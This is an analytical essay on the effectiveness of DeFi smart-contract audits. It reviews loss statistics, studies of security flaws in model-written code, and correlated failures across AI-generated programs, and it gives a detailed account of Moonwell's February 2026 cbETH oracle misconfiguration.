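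Some of the paper's summaries don't match its tables. According to the text, critical and high findings made up between 15% and 17% of the total in every complete year, but the paper's own figures are 22.7% for 2022 and 16.8%, 16.0% and 15.0% for the next three years. The 2022 figure doesn't appear to be a misprint, because the yearly shares roughly match the overall total only if it is included. So the share of critical and high findings fell by about a third in three years. This could be due to better code, a different mix of clients or more reporting of trivial issues.

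Beyer also classifies Ronin, a bridge for moving assets between blockchains, inconsistently. Ronin lost $624 million in March 2022 after thieves obtained five of the nine keys that controlled it. Beyer describes this as a key theft, yet puts all human-vector losses for 2022 at $502 million, so Ronin can't be among them. Including it would raise the human-vector share of all losses from 49.6% to about 58%. The loss is probably counted under access control, which Beyer presents as the one category near the top of both lists. Without Ronin, access control would drop from third to sixth among the losses.

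The human-vector share depends heavily on a few such cases. Leaving out Bybit alone would cut it to 38%. *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, from the bug-bounty company Immunefi, counts DeFi protocols separately from exchanges. It finds that stolen keys and similar failures fell from 30.7% of the protocols' losses in 2022 to about 10%. According to The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%*, Immunefi's rankings leave out Bybit. Both counts can be right, since an exchange that holds customers' coins can lose a great deal if its keys are stolen and may have few contracts to audit.

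### Flaws inside and outside the audit's scope

Of Beyer's 218 incidents, 105 (48%) hit organisations with at least one public audit. Beyer argues that most of these attacks exploited something outside the audit's scope, but documents the causes of only the twelve largest. Beyer counts nine of the twelve as outside the scope and three, at Nomad, Euler and Qubit, as flaws in contracts. Beyer's table seems to include a fourth contract flaw, the $80 million reentrancy attack on FEI and Rari. The attack on Beanstalk might be a fifth, because the thief used a flash loan to borrow enough votes to take the money, and an auditor reading the voting rules could have foreseen this.

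Beyer's table also has at least one gap. Hacken's *2025 Security Report* names the exchange Balancer among "highly audited" projects that thieves hit in 2025. Balancer isn't in the table, although its loss of more than $100 million through a flaw in its contracts should have put it well above the smallest entries.

For *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026. They found a public audit for 68 of the victims and read every report they could find to see whether it covered the route the attacker took. No audit had covered it in 46 cases, at least one had in 20, and the other two were unclear. The 46 cases accounted for 94.4% of the money stolen. Two thefts dominate that figure, but it is still 72.1% without them.

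Auditors therefore missed an exploitable flaw in code within their scope in as many as 20 of these 68 cases. Losses in those 20 cases totaled about $35 million. For two of the victims, Makina and Ekubo, the researchers matched the exploited code to the exact version audited. The other cases are less certain, and an auditor may have reported a flaw that the client then ignored.

The evidence only partly supports OpenZeppelin's claim that the worst exploits come from code added or changed after the last review. Most of the money was stolen through routes that no auditor had examined. But the researchers' "outside" category combines new code with stolen keys and hijacked websites. The two largest cases, Kelp DAO ($292 million) and Drift ($285 million), began with compromised servers and compromised keys, which reviewing every code change would not have addressed.

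The 20 audits that did cover the exploited code had a median age of 18 months, and eight were at least two years old. This seems to fit zkSecurity's view that audits go stale, but nobody has published the ages of audits at similar projects that were not attacked. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells reviews that include an AI scan of code outside the agreed scope, so the main result is convenient for their employer. Each classification also depended on one person's judgement.

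In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues checked whether earlier audit reports had identified the flaws that attackers later used. Of 43 audited projects attacked up to April 2022, auditors had reported the flaw in 7. In 11 they had looked for that type of flaw and missed it, and in 25 the report didn't mention it. Of the 7 projects whose developers had been warned, 3 had done nothing, 1 had partially repaired the flaw and 1 left no clear record. The other 2 had fixed the flaw, but attackers used it anyway.

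The figure of 7 in 43 is not the share of flaws that auditors find, because when an audit leads to a successful repair, there is no attack and the case never enters the sample. Measuring recall requires knowing about the flaws independently of the audit. Seth Hallem's anecdote about Certora is a very crude example. The researcher found three of the seven critical flaws that the model found, a recall of 43% on one job. The true figure could be lower, because flaws that are easy for one reviewer to find are often easy for the other.

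### Why the 48% does not measure effectiveness

Beyer warns against concluding from the 48% that audits don't work. The calculation supports this warning because it includes only victims, not organisations that had an audit and were never attacked.

Imagine 1,000 protocols, of which 100 suffer a theft, 48 of them audited and 52 not. If 300 of the 1,000 had an audit, thieves hit 48 of 300 audited protocols (16%) and 52 of 700 others (7.4%). The audited ones suffered about 2.2 times as often. If 800 had an audit, thieves hit 48 of 800 (6%) and 52 of 200 (26%), so the audited ones suffered only 0.23 times as often. In general, where *p* is the share of all protocols with an audit,

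relative rate = (0.48 / 0.52) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The two rates are equal when *p* is 48%, and published estimates of *p* fall on both sides of that. Landsman and colleagues found that 46% of protocols had an audit before launch, which would make the relative rate 1.1. In an earlier sample, from *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), the share was 73%, which would make the relative rate 0.35. Neither sample matches Beyer's, which also includes exchanges and companies that store coins for customers.

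The 48% share also changes with the year and the dataset. In Beyer's data, the audited share of victims fell from 70% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, and audits can't have improved that much in two years. *Top 100 DeFi Hacks 2025*, by Halborn, another audit firm, reports an audited share of 20% for the hundred largest thefts.

Even if the value of *p* were reliable, another problem would remain, because rich protocols buy more audits and also attract more thieves. As an example, we can compare 1,000 large protocols with 1,000 small ones, assuming that audits halve the risk for every protocol.

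| | Audited | Of which robbed | Unaudited | Of which robbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Small | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| Together | 1,000 | 41 (4.1%) | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) |

Thieves could rob audited protocols about one and a half times as often as unaudited ones even if every audit made its protocol safer, because riskier or more attractive targets may be more likely to get audits. Landsman and colleagues found that protocols were more likely to hire an auditor if they had larger deposits on their first day, more outside funding or more followers, and also if they relied on a price oracle, which is itself a risk. The bias could also run the other way. Careful teams may both write safer code and pay for audits, which would make audits look more effective than they are.

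### Comparing audited and unaudited projects

Zhou and colleagues compared 776 protocols on two blockchains and found that attackers had hit 23 of the 563 with an audit (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 without one (15.5%). They took this as a sign that an audit cuts the risk by a factor of four, but called the result a rough approximation. It is rougher than that suggests, because they checked in June 2022, after the attacks, which protocols had audits. Some victims may have hired auditors only after being attacked, which would make audits look less effective, while protocols that survived had more time to get an audit, which would have the opposite effect. The researchers also did not adjust for protocol size. Among the protocols that were attacked, they found no strong evidence that having an audit or an emergency stop reduced the harm.

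The best study so far is by Landsman and colleagues, who linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 4% of the protocols suffered a hack within six months. In the raw figures, audited protocols fared worse than unaudited ones. When the researchers compared audited protocols with unaudited ones that were similar in size, funding, use of oracles and other visible features, the difference disappeared, and audits had no detectable effect on the chance of a hack or the amount lost.

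Matching can't correct for things that nobody recorded, such as how careful the developers were, so the researchers also looked for something that had pushed some protocols into buying audits for reasons unrelated to their safety. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi project had been audited, and the researchers expected this to put the most pressure on projects whose token holders vote on decisions. The advice raised the audit rate of those projects by about 11 percentage points, and again the researchers detected no effect on hacks. But the increase in audits was barely statistically significant, and an experiment with such a weak push can easily miss a real benefit.

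Hacks are also too rare for a sample of this size to reliably reveal a modest effect. A simple comparison would need about 5,300 audited protocols and as many unaudited ones, more than twice the number in the whole study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hack rate from 4% to 3%. Even if audits prevented a quarter of all hacks, these methods would probably not detect it. They would be much less likely to miss the fourfold effect that Zhou and colleagues reported, so its absence here is a good reason to doubt that figure.

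The choice of auditor may matter more. In some of the models, protocols that hired one of the three firms with the most clients had fewer hacks and smaller losses than those that hired anyone else. There was no difference in another model, which corrected for differences between protocols that buy audits and those that don't. The number of clients is also an odd measure of quality, since a small specialist firm would count as "bottom-tier".

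One of the favourable results depends on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Afterwards, teams with a public code repository hired the largest audit firms less often, presumably because they could check more code themselves, and the researchers used that drop to estimate those firms' effect on hacks. The estimate is valid only if ChatGPT affected hacks solely through the choice of auditor. But the same paper reports that developers of open-source DeFi projects submitted markedly fewer changes on days when ChatGPT was down. Developers were already using it to help write code, so the protocols that didn't hire one of the largest firms may also have had different flaws for an auditor to find.

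## Whether model-written code fails in different ways

Auditors seldom record who or what wrote each function, so their records can't show whether code from the ChatGPT period has new kinds of flaw. Researchers have therefore asked models to write programs and checked them for flaws. Two of these studies used smart contracts, but both tested models that have since been replaced. Larger studies have tested more recent models, but on other kinds of software.

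### Counting flagged contracts

Do and colleagues based their conclusion that model-written code is untrusted on 1,033 Solidity contracts. They had a model describe what each of 52 existing contracts did, then had a second model turn the descriptions into 34 requests, worded as a junior developer might write them. They gave each request about ten times to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (which the paper calls Sonnet 4 in some places and Sonnet 4.5 in others). They then ran Slither on the results and counted a contract as vulnerable if it drew at least one warning of low, medium or high severity.

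By this measure, 47.4% of GPT-4.1's contracts were vulnerable, 53.2% of Gemini's and over 75% of Sonnet's. About 80% of the warnings were of low severity, so these figures don't show that half or more of the contracts could lose money. The researchers also had no comparison group of human-written contracts, which get many warnings too. Perez and Livshits found signs of an attack on very few of the contracts that tools had flagged.

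The requests made some flaws more likely, because the 52 starting contracts came from collections of vulnerable code. One contract pays refunds to a list of addresses and cancels every payment if one fails, so a recipient who refuses the money can block everyone else's refund. The description taken from this contract includes the instruction to "revert the transaction if any refund transfer fails", so a model that follows it will probably reproduce the flaw.

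Sonnet's contracts were also much longer. They averaged 222 lines, against 59 for Gemini and 33 for GPT-4.1, and a longer contract has more places for something to go wrong. Suppose that every line has the same chance *q* of causing a warning, whatever the other lines contain. A contract of *L* lines then has a (1 − *q*)^*L* chance of drawing no warning, so

share flagged = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*L*

*q* = 1 − (1 − share flagged)^(1/*L*)

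For GPT-4.1, *q* is 1 − 0.526^(1/33), or about 1.9%.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts flagged | 47.4% | 53.2% | over 75% |
| Average length in lines | 33 | 59 | 222 |
| Implied chance of a warning per line | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Total warnings per 100 lines | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| High-severity warnings per 100 contracts | 7 | 11 | 5 |

The ranking reverses when warnings are counted per line, and Sonnet has the fewest. Dividing total warnings by total lines gives the same order and doesn't depend on the assumption.

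But the assumption is a poor one. The researchers found that 100 extra lines went with about 15% more warnings, whereas a constant chance per line would give a 200-line contract twice as many as a 100-line one. The likely reason is that most of the risk comes from a few parts of the code. A vault has one function that pays money out, whether the whole contract takes 40 lines or 200, and adding harmless functions lowers the rate per line without making the contract safer. Whoever deploys the contract also takes on its total risk, not the risk per line. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that Sonnet wrote the safest code, but it does show that the headline percentages aren't enough to tell which model was less prone to mistakes.

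They also can't show whether models make new kinds of mistake. Reentrancy was the largest named category for all three models, with 257 of the 1,090 warnings, but a static analyser is bound to report familiar flaws, whoever wrote the code. Do and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect complex flaws or those that depend on market prices, which include some of the most expensive ones. Static analysers also miss simpler flaws. In *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models*, Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues (2026) had a model insert flaws into sound contracts, confirmed 32 of the results as vulnerable, and ran three static analysers on those 32. Each analyser found flaws that another missed, but even together they missed some, and they couldn't process some of the older contracts.

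### The same tasks for people and models

A fairer test gives people and models the same job. In *Beyond Code Similarity*, Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues (2025) took 500 functions from contracts in use on the blockchain, each with a short description its developers had written for users. They had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, write a function from each description. When the original and the model's version both compiled, the researchers ran them on the same inputs and compared the results.

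The models' functions looked a lot like the originals but usually behaved differently. Only 21% to 26% of calls gave the same result, and 7% to 9% of functions matched the original on every input. Giving the models similar contracts as examples raised the best scores to 45% of calls and 23% of functions.

A mismatch isn't always a mistake by the model. In one case, GPT-4o's code rejected a price of zero, a sensible check that the human version lacked. More often, though, the model's version had fewer checks. The paper shows a function that lets a contract's owner change a stored amount. The human version rejects zero, rejects an amount that hasn't changed, stores the new amount, and then updates the prices. GPT-4o's version only rejects zero and stores the amount, which would leave the old prices in place. An auditor reading that function alone would find nothing wrong, because only somebody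 who knew how the prices worked would expect the missing line.

A person given the same one-sentence description might have left out the same line. Unlike the models, the original developers knew the rest of their project, so the study partly measured how much a short description leaves out. The risk is still realistic, because people often give a model an equally short description when they ask for a contract.

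The largest matched comparison covers ordinary software. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects with versions that models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote from each function's description and list of inputs. The table gives the share of functions for which Semgrep, a static analyser, gave at least one security warning.

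| Language | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, so in Python and Java the difference per line is even larger. The researchers think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. If so, short code is a bad sign here, although it looks tidy and scores well on standard measures of maintainability.

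The kinds of flaw differed too. In Python, about six times as many functions had command-injection warnings in code from OpenAI's model as in code written by people (13,419 against 2,243). Command injection lets an outsider's text run as an instruction to the computer. In C, people's code had more buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, and more high-severity warnings overall than any of the models' code. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), covered only Python and Java and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the models' code. That pattern did not hold in C, so we can't assume it holds for Solidity.

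Those models are old, and the OpenAI model used for Python and Java was GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues therefore also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. They had 933 ordinary defects in total, compared with 947 in the human functions. But 30.2% of the model's functions had a security warning, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. Most of the reliable difference was in Python, where 7.5% of the model's functions had a high-severity warning, compared with 1.5% of the human ones. In Java and C, the high-severity rates were about equal.

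Even this gap is probably larger than it would be on everyday work. The researchers chose tasks on which at least two of the older models had made several mistakes of the same type, without selecting for tasks that people find hard. A newer model that tends to make some of the same mistakes will do worse on these tasks than on a random selection. The comparison still suggests that models have caught up with people faster on ordinary defects than on security.

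### Rules that the request leaves out

Static analysers can only flag suspicious-looking code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead tested programs by attacking them as they ran. Its 450 tasks were built from 150 real vulnerabilities, none of them in smart contracts. In each task, an agent had to write a function, a file or a larger part of a program from a specification that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it resisted the original attack.

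The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack for only 25.1%.

The low score doesn't show that models are worse than people, because every task comes from a flaw in somebody's real software, and the original vulnerable programs would all have scored zero. The researchers also favoured flaws that took large repairs in large projects. The benchmark is more useful for comparing one kind of flaw with another.

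| Kind of flaw | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Injected commands and similar | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs | 14.6% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by whether the code shows that a check is needed. A programmer can see from the code that an index might run past the end of a list, and careful programmers check for it without being asked. But the code doesn't show which customers may see which records. Somebody has to decide that, and the specifications didn't include it. By the same reasoning, a model writing a vault should be better at ordering the lines of `withdraw` correctly than at deciding who may change the fee. The results from Do and colleagues don't clearly support this. Slither gave more warnings about reentrancy than about access control in their contracts,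 but it can detect a suspicious order of lines much more easily than a missing permission.

One failed attempt shows how a model's own tests may miss security flaws. The agent Kimi K3 had to write a feature that imports data from uploaded files. It used a standard loading function that also lets a file create objects inside the program, which an attacker can exploit. The agent wrote 33 tests and fixed a bug they revealed. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same loading function and passed all the tests.

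Adding one sentence that asked for secure code with no plausible vulnerabilities raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure programs from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by more than 15 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro barely changed. The scores for exposing private information stayed close to the bottom. A general request for security can lead a model to include a check it could already write, but it doesn't supply the missing rule about who may see which information.

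Models also make up functions and libraries. Do and colleagues mention calls to functions that don't exist, and Improta and colleagues list made-up libraries among the errors that reviewers may not be trained to notice. Inside a contract, the compiler rejects many of these errors. Salzano and colleagues compiled 198 original functions, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's first attempts at them produced only 11 that they could test. A contract that won't compile can't lose anybody's money. Made-up names are more dangerous in the website and scripts around a contract, because the tools that build them download packages by name. If a model makes up a package name, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name, and a developer may install it.

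Most of these mistakes would be familiar to an auditor, although some of them fall outside a normal contract audit.

| Mistake | Would a contract audit look for it? |
|---|---|
| Reentrancy and other known patterns | Yes, and static analysers search for many of them |
| Missing checks on inputs | Yes |
| Missing checks on who may call a function | Yes, but the auditors need to know who should be allowed |
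| A business rule that the request left out or the model misread | Only if someone tells the auditors the rule or they work it out |
| Injected commands, exposed data or passwords in a website or server | Usually not, because the audit covers only the contracts |
| A made-up package in the scripts around the contract | Usually not, for the same reason |

None of the studies found a class of contract flaw that only models produce, which favours Pashov's view that auditors can keep their present methods, at least for code inside the contract. But models are weak at following unstated rules, and they are already better at avoiding some of the known flaws that static analysers catch quickly. This leaves auditors with more of the slow work of finding out what a program is meant to do. The pricing error at Moonwell was the kind of flaw that takes such work to find.

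### One flaw in many programs

An audit covers one client's code, so it won't reveal that a thousand other programs contain the same mistake, which could happen if one model wrote them all. A shared flaw can do far more damage than you would expect from the average flaw rate.

Suppose 1,000 contracts hold $10,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of having a flaw that would let an attacker take all its money. In one case the flaws are independent, and in the other either all the contracts have the same flaw or none does.

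| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected amount exposed | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance that nothing is exposed | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all $10 million is exposed | practically zero | 1% |

If the flaws are independent, between 4 and 17 contracts will nearly always be faulty, exposing $40,000 to $170,000. An insurer with $500,000 in reserve would hardly ever run out. If the flaw is shared, the same insurer will usually pay nothing, but has a 1% chance of owing $10 million. If half of each contract's risk came from a shared flaw and half from a flaw of its own, the expected exposure would be almost unchanged, and there would still be a 0.5% chance of losing the full $10 million.

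Attackers can also justify spending more to find a flaw that many contracts share. Nobody would spend $20,000 to find a flaw in one contract that holds $10,000, but the same work would be well worth it if the flaw opened a thousand contracts. One discovery could also help defenders protect all of those contracts, provided that somebody can find the other owners and warn them. Defenders can search for programs that use a shared library, but two programs from the same model may have the same flaw under different names and in different layouts, with nothing in either to show where it came from.

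No study has measured how often models repeat an exploitable flaw across real contracts. For other software, *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports how often flaws came back when researchers reworded a request. Of the six models, the coding model Composer had the highest recurrence rates, at 35.5% across reworded requests and 46.4% between programs of the same general type. These rates are far from the all-or-nothing case in the example, but far too high for independent flaws that each have a 1% chance of occurring.

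Different models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the six agents each produced working, secure code for between 16.4% and 25.1% of the 450 tasks. If they had succeeded independently at those rates, all six would have failed on about 107 tasks, and there would almost certainly have been no task on which all six succeeded. In fact, all six failed on 252 tasks and all six succeeded on 19. This is partly because some tasks were harder than others, but users are still at risk, since a flaw that is hard for every model to avoid will turn up in many programs.

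*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, and their failures are independent, they should have about 10 × 20 / 100 = 2 failures in common. The programs in the study had far more failures in common than independence would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote, so that one program's error would not matter if most of the others were right, raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Using several models therefore helped, though even programs that failed on different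 tests sometimes had the same underlying mistake.

Programs written by different people also share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million random inputs, and two or more programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of inputs that failed, from 387 for a single program to 131.

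The result with human programmers makes it hard to argue that shared flaws are unique to models. The bigger difference is how many programs one author can affect. Each of the 27 programmers wrote one program, but a popular model can write code for thousands of unrelated customers, so its flaws can spread widely even if it is no more likely than a person to repeat a mistake.

Models can also spread flaws they didn't create. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took real C and C++ projects with known memory errors, removed the code where each error had been, and asked agents to write it again. They prepared two copies of each project. Similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety checks in one copy but not in the other, and the task was otherwise identical.

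The share of secure results was lower for all five models in the copy with unsafe code, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were also affected. The effect was much smaller when the existing code was unrelated to the task. In a separate test with 96 web applications, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of working, secure programs by an average of 3.4 points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4.

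Blockchain projects often start from a copy of another project's public code, which makes this an obvious risk for them. Copies could always inherit a flaw from the original, but an agent might also repeat it in each new function it adds. An auditor who finds a flaw in such a project has good reason to search the rest of the code for others like it. Telling the agents to be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the copying in the C and C++ projects but didn't stop it. When the researchers asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the copying.

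## What changes when the author is a model

An auditor who finds a puzzling line of code can normally ask its author what it is for. If a model wrote the line, the person who submitted it may not know. Moonwell's loss in February 2026 became the standard example of this danger because a model had helped write the change that caused it. The case is weaker evidence against models than the headlines suggested, but its detailed public record shows how several reviewers in a row can approve code without checking what it does.

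### A price that was wrong by a factor of 1,964

Moonwell's users deposit one kind of token as collateral and borrow another. One of these tokens is cbETH, which stands for ether that is earning rewards. The rewards build up, so one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether. Its dollar price in mid-February was therefore

1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,964 per ether = about $2,200 per cbETH

Moonwell already had a "composite" oracle that did this multiplication. The change, MIP-X43, put a "wrapper" contract around each remaining price source on the Base and Optimism networks so that Moonwell could keep some of the profit that traders make from liquidations. It was not supposed to affect prices. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) traces the error to a configuration file. For cbETH on Base, the file named `cbETHETH_ORACLE` instead of the composite oracle. That source supplies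 only the 1.12, which Moonwell's contracts then read as a price in dollars.

The bug arose because a person or a modelchose the wrong price source from a list, and that source had a plausible name. Most accounts describe it as a missing multiplication, which is true of the result but not of how the mistake was made.

MIP-X43 took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February. Lending platforms let anyone "liquidate" a loan whose collateral has lost too much value, by repaying some of the debt and taking collateral of the same value plus a small bonus. Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH and borrowed $11,000. Leaving out the bonus, the figures are:

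| | Correct price | Faulty price |
|---|---|---|
| One cbETH | $2,200 | $1.12 |
| Collateral of 10 cbETH | $22,000 | $11.20 |
| Debt | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Cost of taking all the collateral | Liquidation not allowed | $11.20 |
| Debt left afterwards | – | $10,988.80 |

The liquidator pays $11.20 for tokens worth $22,000. The borrower has no collateral left and little reason to repay the other $10,988.80, which becomes a "bad debt" that the platform is unlikely to recover.

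Automated traders began doing this within the same block. They seized 1,096.317 cbETH, worth about $2.41 million, for which they would have paid only about $1,228 at the faulty price. Other people exploited the error by borrowing cbETH while it was underpriced. Someone whose deposit supported an $80 loan could borrow 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000, and abandon the deposit.

The bad debt came to $1,779,044.83. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, $1,033,393 of it (58%) was owed in cbETH, presumably mostly by people who had borrowed at the faulty price. Most of the rest was owed in ether ($478,998) and the dollar-linked token USDC ($232,584).

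Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to 0.01 four minutes after the change took effect. This blocked new borrowing, but the liquidations continued because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Moonwell wrote in its post-mortem, quoted by Protos, that this period "could not be bypassed". A delay can also help, as it did in 2016 by keeping The DAO's stolen ether within reach.

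The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) describes a plan to compensate 181 borrowers, who lost an average of about $14,800 each. They would share about $310,000 immediately, or 12% of their losses, and get the rest from Moonwell's income over up to a year. The $2.68 million is more than the 1,096 tokens were worth, perhaps because it includes liquidations after the first count. It also overlaps with the bad debt, so adding the two totals would count some of the loss twice. The borrower in the example lost $22,000 of collateral but still has the $11,000.

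### The checks it passed

The faulty entry reached the blockchain through a normal sequence of checks.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Tests existed, but none asked whether a price was realistic |
| Review by a model | GitHub's Copilot read all four changed files and made four comments, but did not catch the error |
| Review by people | They approved the change |
| Vote by token holders | 99.1% voted in favour |
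| Manual check at launch | None, according to Mikko Ohtamaa |

The code did include an assertion that each price was greater than zero, which 1.12 satisfies. MIP-X43 was not supposed to change any price, so a more useful test would have read every price just before and just after a trial switch and reported any that moved by more than, say, 1%. It would have reported the 99.95% drop in the price of cbETH, and writing it would not have required knowing what cbETH was.

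An audit could easily have missed the error too, depending on its scope. Halborn's *Contracts V2 Updates*, a report on an earlier audit of Moonwell, lists the composite oracle contract among the files the auditors read, but excludes "financial-related attacks" and any features added later from the audit's scope. Auditors working to that scope could correctly approve the oracle, and a later configuration file could still connect the market to something else.

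Moonwell had good reason to test for absurd prices. In November 2025, a feed from the oracle supplier Chainlink priced one wrsETH, a token that roughly tracks ether, at about 1.65 million ether, or about $5.8 billion according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. An attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds. A week later, Behnke (2025) pointed out in *Explained*, on Halborn's site, that Moonwell had no guardrails to identify unrealistic prices. The cbETH price went live three months after that, still without such guardrails.

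Such a guardrail would not have prevented every loss. In October 2025, Moonwell's feeds priced three tokens below their exchange prices during a market crash. Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline* explains that an attacker borrowed the underpriced tokens, up to 85–88% of the collateral's value, and sold them. With a limit of 87%, a $100 deposit lets the attacker borrow tokens that the feed values at $87. If the market price is 20% higher, those tokens sell for $104.40, and the attacker can abandon the deposit at a profit. A rule that rejected any price wrong by at least a factor of two would have caught the November and February errors but not the October one.

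The October loss left $1.7 million of bad debt and the November loss left $3.7 million, so the three losses together came to about $7.2 million. Attacks continued after February. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, reports that an attacker manipulated the price of the MAMO token that August and drained almost $9 million. White, in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year*, also lists a $1 million attack on Moonwell's voting system in March. A model's part in one change can't explain why Moonwell lost money this often and in several different ways.

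### Who wrote the faulty entry

According to ForkLog, the auditor Pashov posted on 17 February that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code" and asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded" Solidity. The evidence was a line in the project's public history naming Claude as a co-author. Such a line applies to a whole commit, which is a saved set of changes, so it doesn't show which code the model wrote.

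Rekt lists Claude's specific contributions as a correction to how the code checked a number's type, a way to avoid setting up the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import, and the assertion that prices were above zero. The cbETH entry is not on the list, but Rekt still concludes that "the AI made the error". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, also attributes the faulty code to Claude's co-authorship.

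The model may still have written the entry, since a developer can paste in a model's suggestion without recording it. The record shows only that a model worked on the change and that neither it nor Copilot caught the mistake. If a person typed the entry and Claude tidied the code around it, the model failed more as a reviewer than as an author.

Pashov later softened the criticism, saying that even a senior developer could have made this mistake and blaming the lack of rigorous testing (Web3 is Going Just Great, *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*). This fits Pashov's wider view that auditors needn't treat model-written code differently.

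Ohtamaa gave Claude the same change and asked it to find "what oracle address is incorrect and why, causing the ETH rate to be wrong". Whatever Claude answered, this task was much easier than the reviewers' because he had told it that there was an error, that it was in an address, and that it affected a price in ether. A fair test would mix the faulty change with many sound ones, give no hint, and count false alarms as well as misses. Copilot's review in February was closer to this, but it was only a single trial.

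Protos reported that the contributor's public profile showed more than 1,000 commits in the previous week, which matters more for audits than the co-author line does. At ten hours a day, seven days a week, that is about one commit every four minutes. Some may have been automatic or trivial, but nobody can think hard about 1,000 separate changes in a week. If an auditor had asked about one of them, the developer might not have remembered it.

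### What an auditor needs from the author

Human authors help an audit, mostly informally, by explaining what the code is for, answering questions, fixing the flaws auditors find, remembering what they learned and taking the blame if something goes wrong. A model can do some of this. The rest falls to its operator (the person or company that gave it the task) or to a written specification.

**Explaining intent.** A human author who chooses a price source usually has a reason, even if it is a bad one. When someone asks a model to "enable the wrappers for all remaining markets", the request leaves dozens of small decisions open, and the operator may never think about them. The operator knows the general purpose but had no specific intention for the cbETH entry, so an auditor can't learn one by asking. The model can supply one, but it will be a guess based on the same request and files.

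A written specification can fill much of this gap if somebody writes it before the code and independently of it. For MIP-X43, one sentence stating that no asset's price changes when its wrapper takes over would have been enough. If a developer instead asks a model to document finished code, the model may write that cbETH on Base uses the cbETH/ETH source, and an auditor who compared the document with the code would find nothing wrong.

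No specification covers every decision, but the operator can approve a short list of the ones that money depends on, such as where prices come from, who can change them, and what must stay the same after an upgrade. The auditors can then test the code against that list and ask about anything missing from it.

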